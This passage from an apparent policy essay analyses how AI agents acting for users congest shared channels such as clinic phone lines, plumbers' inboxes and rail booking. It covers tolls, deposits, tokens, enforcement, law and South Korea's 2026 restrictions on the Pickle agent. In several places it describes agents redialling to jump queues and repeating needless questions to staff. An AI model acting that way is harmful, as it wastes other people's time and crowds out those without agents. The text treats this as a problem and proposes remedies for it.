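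Patients also need a way to challenge the system's decision. If an agent can freely request a human review, it has reason to do so every time, and the clinic loses most of the staff time it saved. The clinic could require patients to request the review themselves, which would discourage routine appeals. But it would have to make exceptions for people who use an agent because they find it difficult to phone or write.

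## Charging for attention

A small fee would also stop agents from requesting a human review every time. It lets people make as many requests as they think are worth the price, whereas caps and lotteries limit what each person can ask for.

Consider again the household whose agent rings twelve plumbers. Suppose quotes for the job vary at random between $100 and $200. The cheapest of n quotes averages 100 + 100/(n + 1) dollars, so the nth quote lowers the expected price by

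100 / (n · (n + 1))

dollars. The second quote saves about $17, the fourth saves $5, and the twelfth saves 64 cents. If calls are free, the agent has a reason to make all twelve, even if each quote takes up $4 of a plumber's time. If plumbers charge $4 for a quote, the agent stops after four, because the fifth would save only $3.33.

Economists call a charge equal to the harm done to others a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. In Krishnan and Imas's simulated market, welfare fell when every customer had an agent, and prices recovered most of the loss.

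### Why people join a queue too readily

The harm a caller does by joining a queue depends on how many others arrive later. *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (Naor, 1969) showed that people who consider only their own wait will make the queue too long. In its model, callers arrive at random at an average rate λ, and one server handles them at an average rate μ. Each caller gains R from being served and loses C for every unit of time on the line. New callers see the length of the queue and either join or leave for good.

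A caller who finds i people on the line expects to spend (i + 1)/μ there, and joins if

R ≥ C · (i + 1)/μ

Suppose a clinic has one receptionist, who takes four minutes per call, and 15 people call each hour. A call is worth $12 to each of them, and they value their time at $15 an hour, so each place in the queue costs them $1. Someone who finds 11 people on the line will still join. The time this caller spends is worth the full $12, so they gain nothing and delay everyone who arrives later.

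To find the best limit, suppose the clinic lets at most n people onto the line. When calls arrive as fast as the receptionist can handle them, every length from 0 to n is equally likely. The line is therefore full for 1/(n + 1) of the time and holds n/2 people on average. The net benefit per hour is

λR · n/(n + 1) − C · n/2

Raising the limit from n − 1 to n adds λR/(n(n + 1)) in completed calls and C/2 in waiting. It is worthwhile as long as

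n(n + 1)/2 ≤ λR/C

The right-hand side is 12 here, so the best limit is four people, rather than the twelve callers would choose. Naor proved that for any arrival rate, the best limit is never above the one callers choose.

A toll above $7 and up to $8 makes callers stop at four. An owner who wants to maximize toll income would charge $9.

| | No toll | $7.50 toll | $9 toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people on the line | 12 | 4 | 3 |
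| Calls answered an hour | 13.8 | 12 | 11.25 |
| Average time on the line, minutes | 26 | 10 | 8 |
| Toll income an hour | $0 | $90 | $101 |
| Net benefit left to callers | $76 | $24 | $11 |
| Total net benefit an hour | $76 | $114 | $112.50 |

The $7.50 toll raises the total by half, but callers are much worse off unless the clinic returns the money to them. Naor argues for tolls on the assumption that the money goes back to people or pays for something useful. A cap of four people would produce the same $114, and the callers would keep all of it. Naor recognised this, but warned that the clinic would have to explain such a cap carefully because it seems to defy common sense. When some calls matter more than others, a toll has an advantage over a cap because it turns away the callers with the least to gain rather than whoever rings at a busy moment.

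The toll also reduces useful throughput, because the receptionist is idle more often. Nobody in Naor's model calls back, so the line can't collapse. On a line where long waits lead to repeat calls, a toll could both shorten the wait and raise useful throughput.

Agents make the original problem worse because the user no longer has to wait on hold. If the cost of waiting falls from $15 an hour to $1, callers will join a line of up to 180 people, which takes twelve hours to clear. This barely harms people with agents, but anyone calling without one will give up.

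*Regulating an observable M/M/1 queue* (Haviv and Oz, 2015) reviews several remedies that don't involve money and proposes new ones. One known method is to serve the newest caller first. The person at the back then delays nobody by staying, so they will hang up when that is best for everyone. Agents would defeat this method by hanging up and redialling to become the newest caller.

### Puzzles instead of money

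In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that senders spend computing time on each email. The sender's computer would solve a puzzle for each message, and the recipient's computer would accept only messages that came with a solution. If each puzzle took ten seconds, one email would delay the sender very little, but a million would keep a computer busy for almost four months.

Adam Back independently invented a similar system, Hashcash. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into an unpredictable string of digits. The sender's computer hashes the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number together, changing the number until the result begins with enough zeros. Getting twenty binary zeros takes about a million attempts on average, but the recipient can check the answer with one calculation. A spammer can't reuse a solution for another recipient because it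 contains the original recipient's address.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. They estimated that an average computer sent 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run, and the spammer might want to earn another $1 from it. The highest price they found that spammers had charged was 0.1 cents per email, so a spammer would have to send 2,000 emails a day to make that $2. Each puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds to keep a computer below that number.

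A limit of 2,000 emails a day is 33 times what someone who sends 60 needs. But spammers would buy fast computers, and even the best puzzle designs took four times as long on a slow computer as on a fast one, which reduced the margin to a factor of about eight. Spammers could also hijack other people's computers. If they controlled a million, holding spam to 1% of legitimate email would require puzzles that took nearly six minutes each. That would limit each computer to 250 emails a day, only about four times what the person sending 60 needs.

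Many honest people send far more than the average. Laurie and Clayton checked the outgoing mail of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The two daily limits would have blocked some legitimate mail from 0.62% and 1.56% of them. When they counted by the hour, the puzzles would have held up more legitimate users, 5% or 13%, because many people switch on a computer just before they write. *Proof of Work (Cannot, Can, Does Currently) Work* traces the problem to the very different production costs of honest and malicious senders, and notes that puzzles are especially hard on people with low-power devices.

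Back objected that a system could charge only for first contacts, so friends and colleagues would write to each other for free. Laurie replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004) that this might change the calculation but would add many complications.

Puzzles also waste the computing that senders use to solve them. If each caller in Naor's model had to spend $7.50 on computing instead of paying a $7.50 toll, the clinic would receive nothing and the total net benefit would fall to $24 an hour, which is less than with no charge at all.

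### Deposits that the recipient can keep

*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed an "attention bond". A stranger who wants to send a message must first put up a sum the recipient has chosen. The recipient reads the message and then either keeps the money or returns it.

Suppose dealing with a message takes $4 worth of a plumber's time, and sending one is free. The table compares a filter that blocks everything the plumber doesn't want, a $5 tax on every message, and a $5 bond.

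| Message | Worth to sender | Worth to plumber | Filter | Tax | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market survey | $1 | $0 | Blocked | Not sent | Not sent |
| Student's request for advice | $20 | $0 | Blocked | Sent, plumber loses $4 | Sent, plumber keeps $5 |
| Neighbour's tip about a job | $1 | $50 | Delivered | Not sent | Sent, plumber returns $5 |

The bond gives the best result for all three messages because senders know what they are sending. The survey company expects to lose its $5, and the neighbour expects to get the money back. The plumber doesn't have to sort the messages before reading them, and the student's $5 pays for the interruption.

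However, the neighbour will write only if she trusts the plumber to return the bond. Loder and colleagues acknowledge that recipients may lie about their preferences to capture some of the sender's gain. A plumber who depends on local goodwill has a reason to be honest, but a recipient who will never hear from the sender again has much less reason to be.

Loder and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kraut and others on email stamps. Charging made people send fewer messages and choose them more carefully, and a charge that varied with use reduced messages more than a flat fee for access. This suggests that a subscription such as Muse's will limit calls less than even a small fee per call. Recipients in the experiment did not treat postage as a sign that a message was valuable.

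### Why email stayed free

Some companies tried to charge senders. IronPort ran a "Bonded Sender" programme, and in 2006 Yahoo and AOL planned to charge bulk senders for direct access to inboxes. In *How to kill spam dead in its tracks*, Van Alstyne told BU Today that the plan would probably reduce fraudulent email but increase unsolicited advertising, because advertisers could pay. *Investigating pricing solutions to combat spam* (Joseph and Thevaranjan, 2008) compares this kind of postage, which amounts to a tax, with a bond that the sender forfeits if the recipient objects.

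Payment never became a general condition for sending email, probably for several reasons. The first people to demand it would have lost mail from everyone who had no way to pay. There was also no cheap payment system. Laurie and Clayton noted in 2004 slides that electronic cash had not arrived, and that one cent per email would come to $91 billion a year, which matches their estimate of legitimate email alone. The best commercial filters had already cut spam to about 6% of a person's legitimate mail, so a payment system would have helped less.

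Fraud was another obstacle, because someone who hijacked a computer could spend its owner's stamps or bonds. The blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* objected that attention bonds would cost billions of dollars to build and become "a non-stop source of fraud and scams".

Agents that can pay remove some of the obstacles to charging for messages. A person would tire of approving a five-cent charge for every message, but an agent can approve the charges within a monthly budget. A few vendors supply most of the well-known agents, so they could introduce a payment system much faster than millions of email users could.

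In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect such charges to spread as agents flood employers with job applications and websites with traffic. Platforms might respond by charging for each post, requiring proof that a user is a unique person, or giving agents a separate entrance with a login, rate limits and prices that software can read. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for many websites, already offers "pay-per-crawl", which lets site owners charge agents that fetch their pages. The paper presents these responses as likely but does not estimate how well they would work.

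Charging for a web page is easier than charging for a plumber's time, because software can take the payment and deliver the page at once. A plumber would need a way to receive bonds and settle disputes about them. Cheap payments would also allow new kinds of fraud. Someone could list a hundred fake plumbing firms and keep the bond from every agent that contacted them. And if agent vendors covered the charges out of a flat subscription, users would again have no reason to limit their agents' calls. Agent payments will therefore probably work on websites and booking pages well before they work on phone lines.

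### Pricing an agent's questions

A price can help agents share a person's attention even if nobody pays it. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several agents that work for one person and sometimes lack a fact they need. In each period, an agent can search old records for the fact, do other work or ask the person. The person is available with probability *a* and answers at most one question per period. Searches, questions, answers and delays all have costs, and a central controller tries to keep the total low.

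For each pair of tasks, the controller calculates a "pairwise price of shared attention". This is the extra cost when two tasks share one person instead of each having their own. If both agents are stuck and only the person can help, the price is

min(w₁, w₂) / a

where w₁ and w₂ are the costs of delaying each task for one period. Suppose the person is available half the time and the delays cost 4 and 1. The controller puts the more urgent question first, and the other waits two extra periods on average, at a cost of 2.

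Wang and colleagues tested this method on 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks. Its costs averaged 0.07% above the best possible, compared with 1.24% for a similar method that ignored the delay to other tasks. It also beat three simple rules, such as "always ask", by 18% to 31% on average. With 48 tasks, counting the delay to other tasks reduced costs by 12%.

In another test, GPT-6.1 Sol chose suppliers in groups of four purchases. Each search cost 1.5 and had a 24% chance of finding the missing requirement. The person was available a quarter of the time, each period of delay cost 1, and each answer cost 0.5. For an agent with no other work left, a successful search saves about 4.5 in waiting and answering. The expected saving is 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, which is less than the search cost, so the agent should ask the person. But if the search succeeds, another agent may also get its answer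 four periods sooner. Including that benefit raises the expected saving to 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04, which is more than the search cost, so the agent should search.

In this setting, agents that took the price into account asked three questions per group instead of four, and total costs fell by 11%. The savings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27% across only ten groups. When the person was always available and searches were expensive, the price made no difference.

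Wang and colleagues also found that the best agents don't always ask the fewest questions. An agent with other work to do may save time by asking early and withdrawing its question if it finds the answer first. A clinic could similarly let agents cancel callback requests they no longer need. The pricing method would be harder for a clinic to use, because it depends on one controller that knows how much harm each delay causes, and agents from rival vendors would have reason to exaggerate that harm.

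### A fee each time a user sends an agent

Hasan (2025), in *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets*, proposes a real payment. Many websites earn money by showing advertisements to people, and advertisers gain nothing when an agent reads the page instead. In Hasan's model, a user sends an agent if the benefit, Δu, is greater than the user's own cost, c. Each such visit costs the publisher an advertising view worth v and earns the AI company a profit m. The visit is worthwhile overall only if

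Δu − c > v − m

A fee of v − m for each visit would make users take the publisher's loss into account. If a view is worth 2 cents (v) and the AI company earns half a cent (m), the fee is 1.5 cents.

Hasan also concludes that a publisher always earns more by charging agents than by blocking them or doing nothing. The proof assumes that the publisher's toll does not change how many agents visit, so it supports tolls as a source of income but not as a way to reduce traffic.

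A fixed fee suits advertising because each lost view is worth about the same, but the harm from a phone call depends on when it arrives. The Monday call that took a combined hour from 45 other people did $15 of harm if they value their time at $15 an hour, while the same call on a quiet afternoon would do none. A clinic's fee would therefore need to vary with the queue, and the agent would need to know the fee before calling.

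### Wealth, need and the right to call

Naor's calculation assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. A $7.50 toll is half an hour's pay for someone who earns $15 an hour, but less than five minutes' pay for someone who earns $100 an hour. If the lower earner has an infection and the higher earner wants to move a routine check-up, the toll may turn away the person with the greater need. Dividing the revenue equally among all patients would help with the cost of living, but the infected patient might still not call.

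Free queues favour people who have time to wait, and AI agents that wait on their users' behalf remove this bias only for people who can afford them. Charging for attention on top of the agent's subscription would make money matter even more.

Naor also states that a toll suits only a service that can turn people away, because it works only by persuading some of them not to join. An emergency line exists to answer everyone in danger, and a caller who hesitates over a fee may die. A benefits office shouldn't deter valid claims either, and many claimants have no money to spare. In Naor's model, someone who leaves the queue loses nothing, but a patient who puts off a call may need more expensive treatment later.

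Charges are easier to defend between businesses, or when someone asks for a favour. A plumber has no duty to quote for every job, and a household that finds $4 too much can ask fewer plumbers.

### When the owner keeps the money

An owner's interest can differ from the callers', as the $9 toll in the clinic example shows. It brings in $11 an hour more than the $7.50 toll, but turns away more people and leaves callers with less than half as much. Naor found that an owner maximizing revenue never chooses a longer queue than the one that is best for everyone, and often chooses a shorter one.

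This tendency to overcharge depends on the model's assumptions. Hilderbrand and Edelson (1975) showed in *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes* that if all callers value their time equally, a profit-seeking owner will set the best toll as long as it can also charge a separate fixed fee. If callers value their time differently, the most profitable toll may be above, below or equal to the best one. A line shared by agents and people fits the second case, so we can't predict from theory alone whether the owner will charge too much or too little.

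A paid fast lane creates a clearer conflict of interest. Callers will pay more to skip the free queue when it is slow, so the owner profits from understaffing it. A cable company that sold priority on its own complaints line could lengthen the wait in this way. The firm enQ also stood to gain from long waits at the IRS, but it had no control over IRS staffing.

Charging for complaints is also unfair when the company is at fault, such as when a customer has to pay to correct a wrong bill. The company could refund the fee for valid complaints, but it would then be judging its own mistakes. One safeguard is to send the fees to a fund that the company doesn't control.

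### Deposits, free allowances and tokens

A refundable deposit costs honest callers much less than a toll. Suppose a clinic takes a $5 deposit with each request and keeps it only if staff judge that the request repeats an earlier one. If staff wrongly keep 2% of honest callers' deposits and correctly keep 90% of those for repeats (both rates are invented), an honest request costs 10 cents on average and a repeat costs $4.50. The repeat costs 45 times as much, compared with the margins of four to eight that Laurie and Clayton calculated for puzzles.

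The deposit also has to be large enough. In the retry game, an agent that rang again when nobody else did was 25 percentage points more likely to get an answer by nine o'clock. If that answer is worth $12, the gain is worth $3, so a $5 deposit would usually deter the call. But once half the agents are ringing again, the gain rises to about 95 points, or $11.40, and a $5 deposit is too small. So the clinic would need to introduce the deposit before repeat calls became common.

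Even a refundable $5 deposit can deter someone who has only $5. The vendor could pay the deposits for all its customers instead, which would give it a direct reason to stop its agents from sending repeat requests. Patients who phone the clinic themselves would pay nothing. The clinic should not keep forfeited deposits, because it would then profit from labeling honest requests as repeats.

Equal free allowances would spare most people from paying. In Laurie and Clayton's data, 93.5% of customers sent fewer than 60 emails a day, so a free allowance of 60 would have covered them. A spammer with a million hijacked computers could have sent at most 60 million free emails a day, about a thousandth of the spam at the time. Equal allowances work only if nobody can claim extra ones under false names. A clinic using them would also have to give larger allowances to patients with long illnesses, who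 would otherwise pay the most because they are ill.

Tokens that people can't buy would remove the advantage of wealth. Each patient might get ten a month for routine requests. A call at eight in the morning would take three tokens, and a call in the afternoon would take one. Patients could then show which requests mattered most to them, much as new economists do with their two signals to employers. Calls that a nurse judged urgent would need no tokens.

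The clinic would have to make tokens expire and tie each one to a patient. Otherwise, a booking service could collect unused tokens from healthy people and sell them to whoever paid most. Some poorer patients might want to sell, but they would give up part of their access to a doctor, perhaps shortly before they needed it. As with free allowances, patients with long illnesses would need more tokens than others.

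## Deciding who enforces the rules

No single organisation can catch every breach of a backoff norm, so several have to share enforcement. Suppose a patient's agent rings ten clinics at once to find the earliest blood test. Each clinic gets one polite call and has no reason to object. The phone company can see all ten calls but not their purpose. Only the agent's developer knows about all ten and why the agent made them. If the patient also gives the task to a rival company's agent, neither developer knows about the other agent's calls, and only a clinic that hears from both agents can spot the duplicate.

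### What each enforcer can see, do and gain

| Possible enforcer | What it can see | What it can do | What it stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | All its users' requests and their purpose | Build in limits that users can't lift | May lose customers to pushier products |
| Channel owner | Every request to its own channel | Merge, delay or refuse requests; approve certain agents | Shorter queues, but also fewer complaints and weaker rivals |
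| Phone carrier or mail provider | Senders, times and volumes across many channels | Label, slow or block a sender | Happier customers; may sell an agent of its own |
| App store | The app and complaints about it | Reject or remove the app | Commission on sales; may belong to a company with its own agent |
| Standards body | Whatever tests its members bring | Publish a common rule | Influence, if companies adopt the rule |
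| Government | Complaints, and what it can compel companies to disclose | Fine companies or require access | Public approval; may favour domestic companies |

Developers can act earliest, because they can stop a call before anyone's phone rings. *Why Koreans love viral AI agent Pickle* (Moon, 2026) reports that Pickle, a calling agent popular in South Korea, tells whoever answers that it is an AI, and that its users can't turn the announcement off. A developer could also set a limit on repeat calls that users can't turn off, and cap the total calls that all its users' agents make to one number. But only a developer that serves a large share of a clinic's callers has much to gain from limiting their calls.

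Channel owners have the best evidence about their own queues. They can merge duplicate requests or serve patients in order without anyone's permission. This kind of isolation largely enforces itself, because an agent that calls again gains nothing. Owners are less effective when the harm is spread across many of them. The eleven plumbers who each lose a few minutes to one household's agent, for example, will probably never discuss it with each other.

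A carrier could notice the twelve calls, since it knows which number called which and for how long. But it can't tell a repeat from a new question unless it listens in, which would be a worse intrusion than the congestion. American carriers already sign many calls digitally under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which helps the receiving carrier check whether the caller has a right to the number shown. This makes it harder to evade a block by faking numbers, but the signature doesn't identify the agent that is talking or the person it serves.

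App stores can enforce rules less precisely, because removing an app punishes every user for the behaviour of a few. They also see little of what an agent does. Pickle, for example, runs its web browser on remote servers rather than on the user's phone. An app store could still remove an app whose agents hide that they are software, and a reviewer can test for this with a few calls.

### Internet standards and voluntary audits

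The Internet's engineers wrote congestion control rules without appointing anyone to enforce them. Sally Floyd made the case for the rules in RFC 2914, *Congestion Control Principles* (2000), warning that developers who compete on speed could drive each other towards ever more aggressive software until the network was chronically congested. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the RFC, can decline to standardise a bad design, but it can't fine a company or disconnect it.

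Internet providers don't do much policing either. Most forward packets in order of arrival, according to *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services* by Philip, Seshan and colleagues. They describe two companies that responded very differently to evidence of unfairness. After researchers showed that Google's BBR could take an outsized share of bandwidth, Google quickly produced a new version. The file-sharing service Mega often left competing services less than 10% of their fair share, partly because it opens several connections to transfer one file. Mega had not fixed this when Philip and colleagues wrote the paper.

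Publicity is unlikely to work on a small firm whose selling point is how persistent its agents are. The company it did work on had a reputation to protect and traffic of its own that could suffer if rivals retaliated.

Philip and colleagues propose "congestion safety audits", modelled on security audits, which check a company's precautions but don't guarantee that nobody will break in. The developer first chooses a goal and a minimum standard. For example, it might aim for proportional fairness and treat it as a fault if a competitor using one of the five most popular programs gets less than 25% of its proportional share. It then tests new versions against competing traffic and keeps the results. Finally, it commits to fixing faults by a deadline, such as 180 days, because failing to fix an unfair result counts against the developer more than the result itself.

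A calling-agent developer could do the same with simulated receptionists, but both example numbers would be too lax. A minimum of a quarter of the fair share would let a patient's chance in the retry game fall from 75% to 19% before the developer had to act. 180 days is far too long when an update can change a clinic's load overnight. A week would be more reasonable, with a switch that lets the developer turn off the new behaviour at once.

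Philip and colleagues also discuss a harm-based standard, which accepts new software if it harms others no more than existing software does. Clinics could measure this harm in staff minutes. Suppose a first call takes four minutes and each repeat call takes two. If people who phone for themselves average half a repeat call per matter, each matter takes 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 minutes. An agent that makes two repeat calls takes eight minutes and fails the test. An advantage of this standard is that nobody has to settle which kind of fairness is best.

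The audits are still a proposal, so no one knows whether they would change what companies do. A developer could also pass by testing only easy cases. The results would be more convincing if clinics supplied the test conditions and an outside laboratory ran the tests.

### What mail providers achieved

Email has had stronger enforcement because a few companies run most inboxes. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to prove that their messages come from the domain they name, to offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing, and to keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Google applies the rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. Senders that ignore them risk having their mail delayed, sent to spam or refused.

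Google later announced that Gmail users had received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. This is good evidence that senders will adopt a technical standard when they need it to reach people's inboxes. It is weaker evidence that such a standard reduces congestion, because a message can carry a valid signature and still waste the reader's time.

The rules would also miss most user-loyal agents. If 5,000 households each have an agent that emails twelve plumbers, the agents send 60,000 messages, but no household comes near the bulk threshold. To catch this, the mail provider would need to count messages by developer, so each message would need a label identifying the agent's developer. The provider could then apply a complaint limit to each developer. At a limit of 0.3%, a developer whose agents sent 60,000 messages would have to keep complaints below 180.

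A mail provider that also sells an agent, as Google does, could easily abuse such a limit. It would need to publish the complaint rates for its own agent alongside those for rival agents.

### Ticket bots, robocalls and the reverse case

American law has dealt with automated buyers and callers for years, but lawmakers mostly had resellers and telemarketers in mind. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, forbids getting around the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or the order in which people buy. It covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce it.

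The Act applies to more than resellers, so an agent that defeats a test for bots to buy its user two concert tickets may break the law even if the user plans to attend. But the Act doesn't cover bookings for clinics, plumbers or trains. Enforcement has been slow. The FTC brought its first cases, against three New York ticket brokers, in January 2021, more than four years after the Act passed. The judgments came to $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest.

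South Korea's ticket laws also focus on resale. According to Edaily's *매크로 돌려 공연표 선점해 암표로 수억원 이득…경찰, 157명 검거* (2026), police there caught 157 people in 126 cases in six months for using automated programs, known as macros, to buy up show and train tickets and resell them. Seoul Shinmun's *직링·아옮… 플옵표 팔아요”… 법망 빈틈 파고드는 암표상* (2026) explains that a revised law lets prosecutors charge ticket touts whether or not they used a macro, but prosecutors must prove that the seller traded habitually and as a business. Someone who travels in a cancelled seat that their agent grabbed is not trading habitually or as a business.

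Robocall law comes closer to covering agents that phone businesses. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial voice or an autodialler, a machine that dials numbers automatically. The person who gets an illegal call can claim $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial, although since a Supreme Court decision in 2025 courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act. Federal law probably treats calls from a user's agent as follows:

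| Call by a user's agent | Likely position |
|---|---|
| To a clinic's ordinary landline | Lawful without consent |
| To a plumber's mobile phone | Needs consent, which the plumber probably gave by advertising the number for work |
| To a doctor's emergency line | Unlawful without consent, unless the call is about an emergency |
| Tying up two or more of a business's lines at once | Unlawful only with an autodialler |
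| Ringing the same number again and again | A crime only if the caller intends to harass |

The rule against tying up several lines comes closest to a congestion rule, but it covers only autodiallers. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that an autodialler must use a random or sequential number generator. An agent that looks up the clinic's number and dials it doesn't use one, so ten agents could occupy every line without breaking this rule. The harassment rule doesn't help either, because an agent calling to book an appointment isn't trying to harass anyone.

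Lawmakers could close the gap by protecting multi-line businesses from any automated caller that ignores a posted limit on repeat calls. They would have to penalize the developer or someone who deliberately removes a safeguard. Otherwise a patient could owe $500 because of a retry setting they didn't know about.

Governments can sometimes act faster by asking companies to cooperate than by imposing rules. Philip and colleagues recall that during the COVID pandemic, European regulators asked large Internet services to lower their sending rates. Netflix and YouTube reduced their video quality within days. A health ministry could make a similar request to the main agent developers during an epidemic, when every clinic's line is busy at once. Such requests work only while a few companies account for most of the load.

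### Proving whom an agent serves

To limit each patient to one open request, a clinic needs to know which patient an agent is calling for. It also needs to know that the patient asked for the call and what they allowed the agent to do. Otherwise, a stranger's agent could cancel the patient's appointment and take the slot. The clinic also needs to know which developer to contact if the agent misbehaves.

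Businesses have ways to check whether a person may act for a customer. Korean phone companies accept some applications from a representative who brings a power of attorney and identification (안, 2026, *고객님, AI세요?*), but they have no settled way to check what a customer has delegated to an AI agent.

Many agents avoid the question by logging in as the user. This makes the agent and the user look the same to the website and usually lets the agent do everything the user can. A user who wants help booking a blood test may not want the agent to read the results.

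A permission that covers only certain tasks would be safer. The patient could sign in to the clinic's website and allow an agent to book and cancel routine appointments until the end of June, but not to see medical records. The clinic would give the agent a code for those tasks. When the agent rang, the automated phone system would take the code, identify the patient and check for an open request before a receptionist picked up. The patient could cancel the code at any time without changing their password. Many websites already grant limited access this way through a standard called OAuth.

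If checking identity by hand added a minute to every four-minute call, the receptionists would settle 36 matters an hour instead of 45. The checks could then use more of the clinic's capacity than they saved by preventing repeat calls.

How much privacy people lose depends on who issues the proof and who can compare records. A clinic already knows its patients, so a code that works only at that clinic reveals little. A single agent ID for every channel would reveal much more, because a developer, a clinic and a benefits office could use it to link the same person's illnesses, debts and house repairs. If one central service had to approve each request, it would also have a record of whom everyone contacts and when.

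Separate codes for each channel prevent most of this, but they also keep clinics from discovering that one patient's agent has contacted ten of them. Any record that revealed this would also show where a sick person has looked for care. It would be better to limit how many clinics the agent can contact within the agent, since its developer already has the information, and have an auditor check that the limit works.

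A plumber needs less proof than a clinic and may only have to know that a request comes from a real household that has not already asked for a quote. Cryptographic credentials can prove this without revealing a name. But somebody has to issue them, which brings back the problem of people without documents.

### South Korea, October to December 2026

These questions became urgent in South Korea within a few weeks. On 14 October 2026, a six-person Silicon Valley start-up with Korean founders released a test version of Pickle, which makes calls, books tables and shops in Korean. Unlike Muse's calling feature, Pickle is free within usage limits. Moon reports that its daily users increased nearly 39-fold between 26 October and 28 November, to 221,000. Its monthly users rose from 34,000 in October to about 577,000 in November, according to 유 (2026) in *'문 열어주되 열쇠는 쥔다'…유통업계, 對AI 쇼핑 주도권 사수*.

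On 11 November the AI assistant Pickle added a link to KakaoTalk, a messaging service, and withdrew it a day later, citing slow connections. Kakao, which owns KakaoTalk, said it had taken no action against Pickle (박, 2026, *AI 비서 '피클' 이용자 급증…네이버·카카오, 어디까지 문 열까*). The same article, published on 24 November, reports that Naver, which runs South Korea's largest web portal, had decided not to answer agents that phoned its customer centre. Naver's reason was that nobody had established whether an agent could legally represent a customer.

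By 26 November the three mobile phone companies, SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus, had also limited calls from agents. 안 reports that some agents had repeated the same question or kept asking unnecessary ones, which delayed other customers. Staff might still answer agents' general questions, but they would call the account holder if a request required proof of identity.

On 25 November Eom Yeol, who heads AI policy at the science ministry, said the ministry was already considering an amendment to the AI Basic Act, the country's main AI law, to define agents and set rules for them. A day earlier the national Internet security agency had advised people to give agents only the permissions they need and to approve important actions themselves.

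Pickle had begun watching sold-out trains for cancelled seats and booking them for users, according to ETNews' *AI 에이전트로 티켓·체험단 선점?* (2026). Korail, the state railway, blocked it in November. Korail's system treats an agent's remote browser as a macro or unauthorised tool, and customers whose agents repeatedly trigger the block can permanently lose their membership accounts.

On 2 December Korail agreed to let agents from three government-backed groups search for, book and pay for tickets through an official API, which lets programs exchange data without operating the website. The groups, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, planned to launch their agents on 15 December. *State-backed AI agents' access to rail booking raises fair competition concerns* (Nam, 2026) quotes Korail's defence that it restricts all unapproved automation, domestic or foreign. An official at a start-up responded by asking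 whether everyone would have an equal chance to use the API.

Shopping sites tightened their rules in the same week. IANS's *Controversy surrounding AI agents grows in S. Korea* reports that Musinsa, a fashion retailer, announced it would restrict automated services that acted for customers from 1 December. Naver blocked Pickle from logging in to users' accounts from 2 December. On 4 December the online retailer Coupang began requiring prior written approval for agents, unless they used a method it had already permitted.

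The science ministry also met the companies on 4 December. OpenAI, Google and Pickle attended, along with Naver, Kakao, the three phone companies and several booking and delivery platforms. 홍 (2026), in *AI에이전트 시대 열린다...정부·업계, 협력 방안 논의*, reports that the companies preferred cooperating with each other to discussing new regulation while agents were at such an early stage. The ministry plans to keep the group going, add members, and study foreign examples and conditions in Korea. 홍 mentions no agreed limit on calls or way to prove delegation.

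Pickle's chief executive, Park Chae-geun, told reporters after the meeting that platforms had described many difficulties to the company and that its first priority was a safe, stable service. *피클, 가입자 본인 확인과 권한 위임 범위 파악 어려워* (서, 2026) reports that the restrictions were still in place on 6 December.

### Which restrictions were about congestion

The companies gave several reasons, and only some concern the load on a shared channel:

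| Company | Restriction | Reason related to load | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone companies | Limited service for agents that call | Repeated questions that delay other callers | Identity, scope of permission, liability |
| Naver | No answer to agents at the customer centre; no Pickle login | "Service stability", for the login block | Legal standing, user protection |
| Coupang | Prior approval | A right to restrict tools that disrupt other users' access | Personal data, safe shopping |
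| Korail | Block on unapproved agents | System stability | Equal access to tickets, security, privacy, liability |
| Musinsa | Block on automated services; product trials only through its app | None | Equal access to trials, genuine reviews, account security |

The phone companies have the clearest case of congestion in the sense used here, because agents took up the time of people whom other customers were waiting to reach. But 안 doesn't give the number of calls or the length of the delays, so we can't tell whether the problem was serious or just new and annoying.

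The remedy also addresses identity better than congestion. Staff may still answer an agent that asks the same general question five times. When a request needs proof of identity, the company makes a second call, which can add to staff time. If the agent's call takes one minute and the call to the customer takes four, the request uses five minutes of staff time instead of four. Limiting each agent call to, for example, three minutes or one repeated question would reduce congestion more directly.

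At Korail, load and fairness are separate problems that are easy to confuse. If a train has one cancelled seat and 200 people want it, 199 will be disappointed even if the website works perfectly. An agent that checks every minute increases the load on the system and gives its user a better chance of getting the seat. A faster computer would solve only the load problem.

In October, 이 and 정 (2026) reported in *추석 기차표 덜 기다릴 수 있었는데”…코레일, 기술 문제로 서버 증설 중단* that Korail had planned to spend 4.6 billion won on extra servers to shorten the online wait for holiday tickets, but dropped the plan because of a compatibility problem with its existing equipment. Pickle launched after the holiday, so it can't have caused those waits.

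An official API would help with security and responsibility, because Korail would know which company sent each request. It wouldn't make access to seats more equal. If the approved agents can check for cancellations all day, their users will have the same advantage over other passengers that Pickle's users had. To remove that advantage, Korail would need to draw lots for cancelled seats or keep a waiting list, and either method would work with unapproved agents too.

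### Congestion as a pretext

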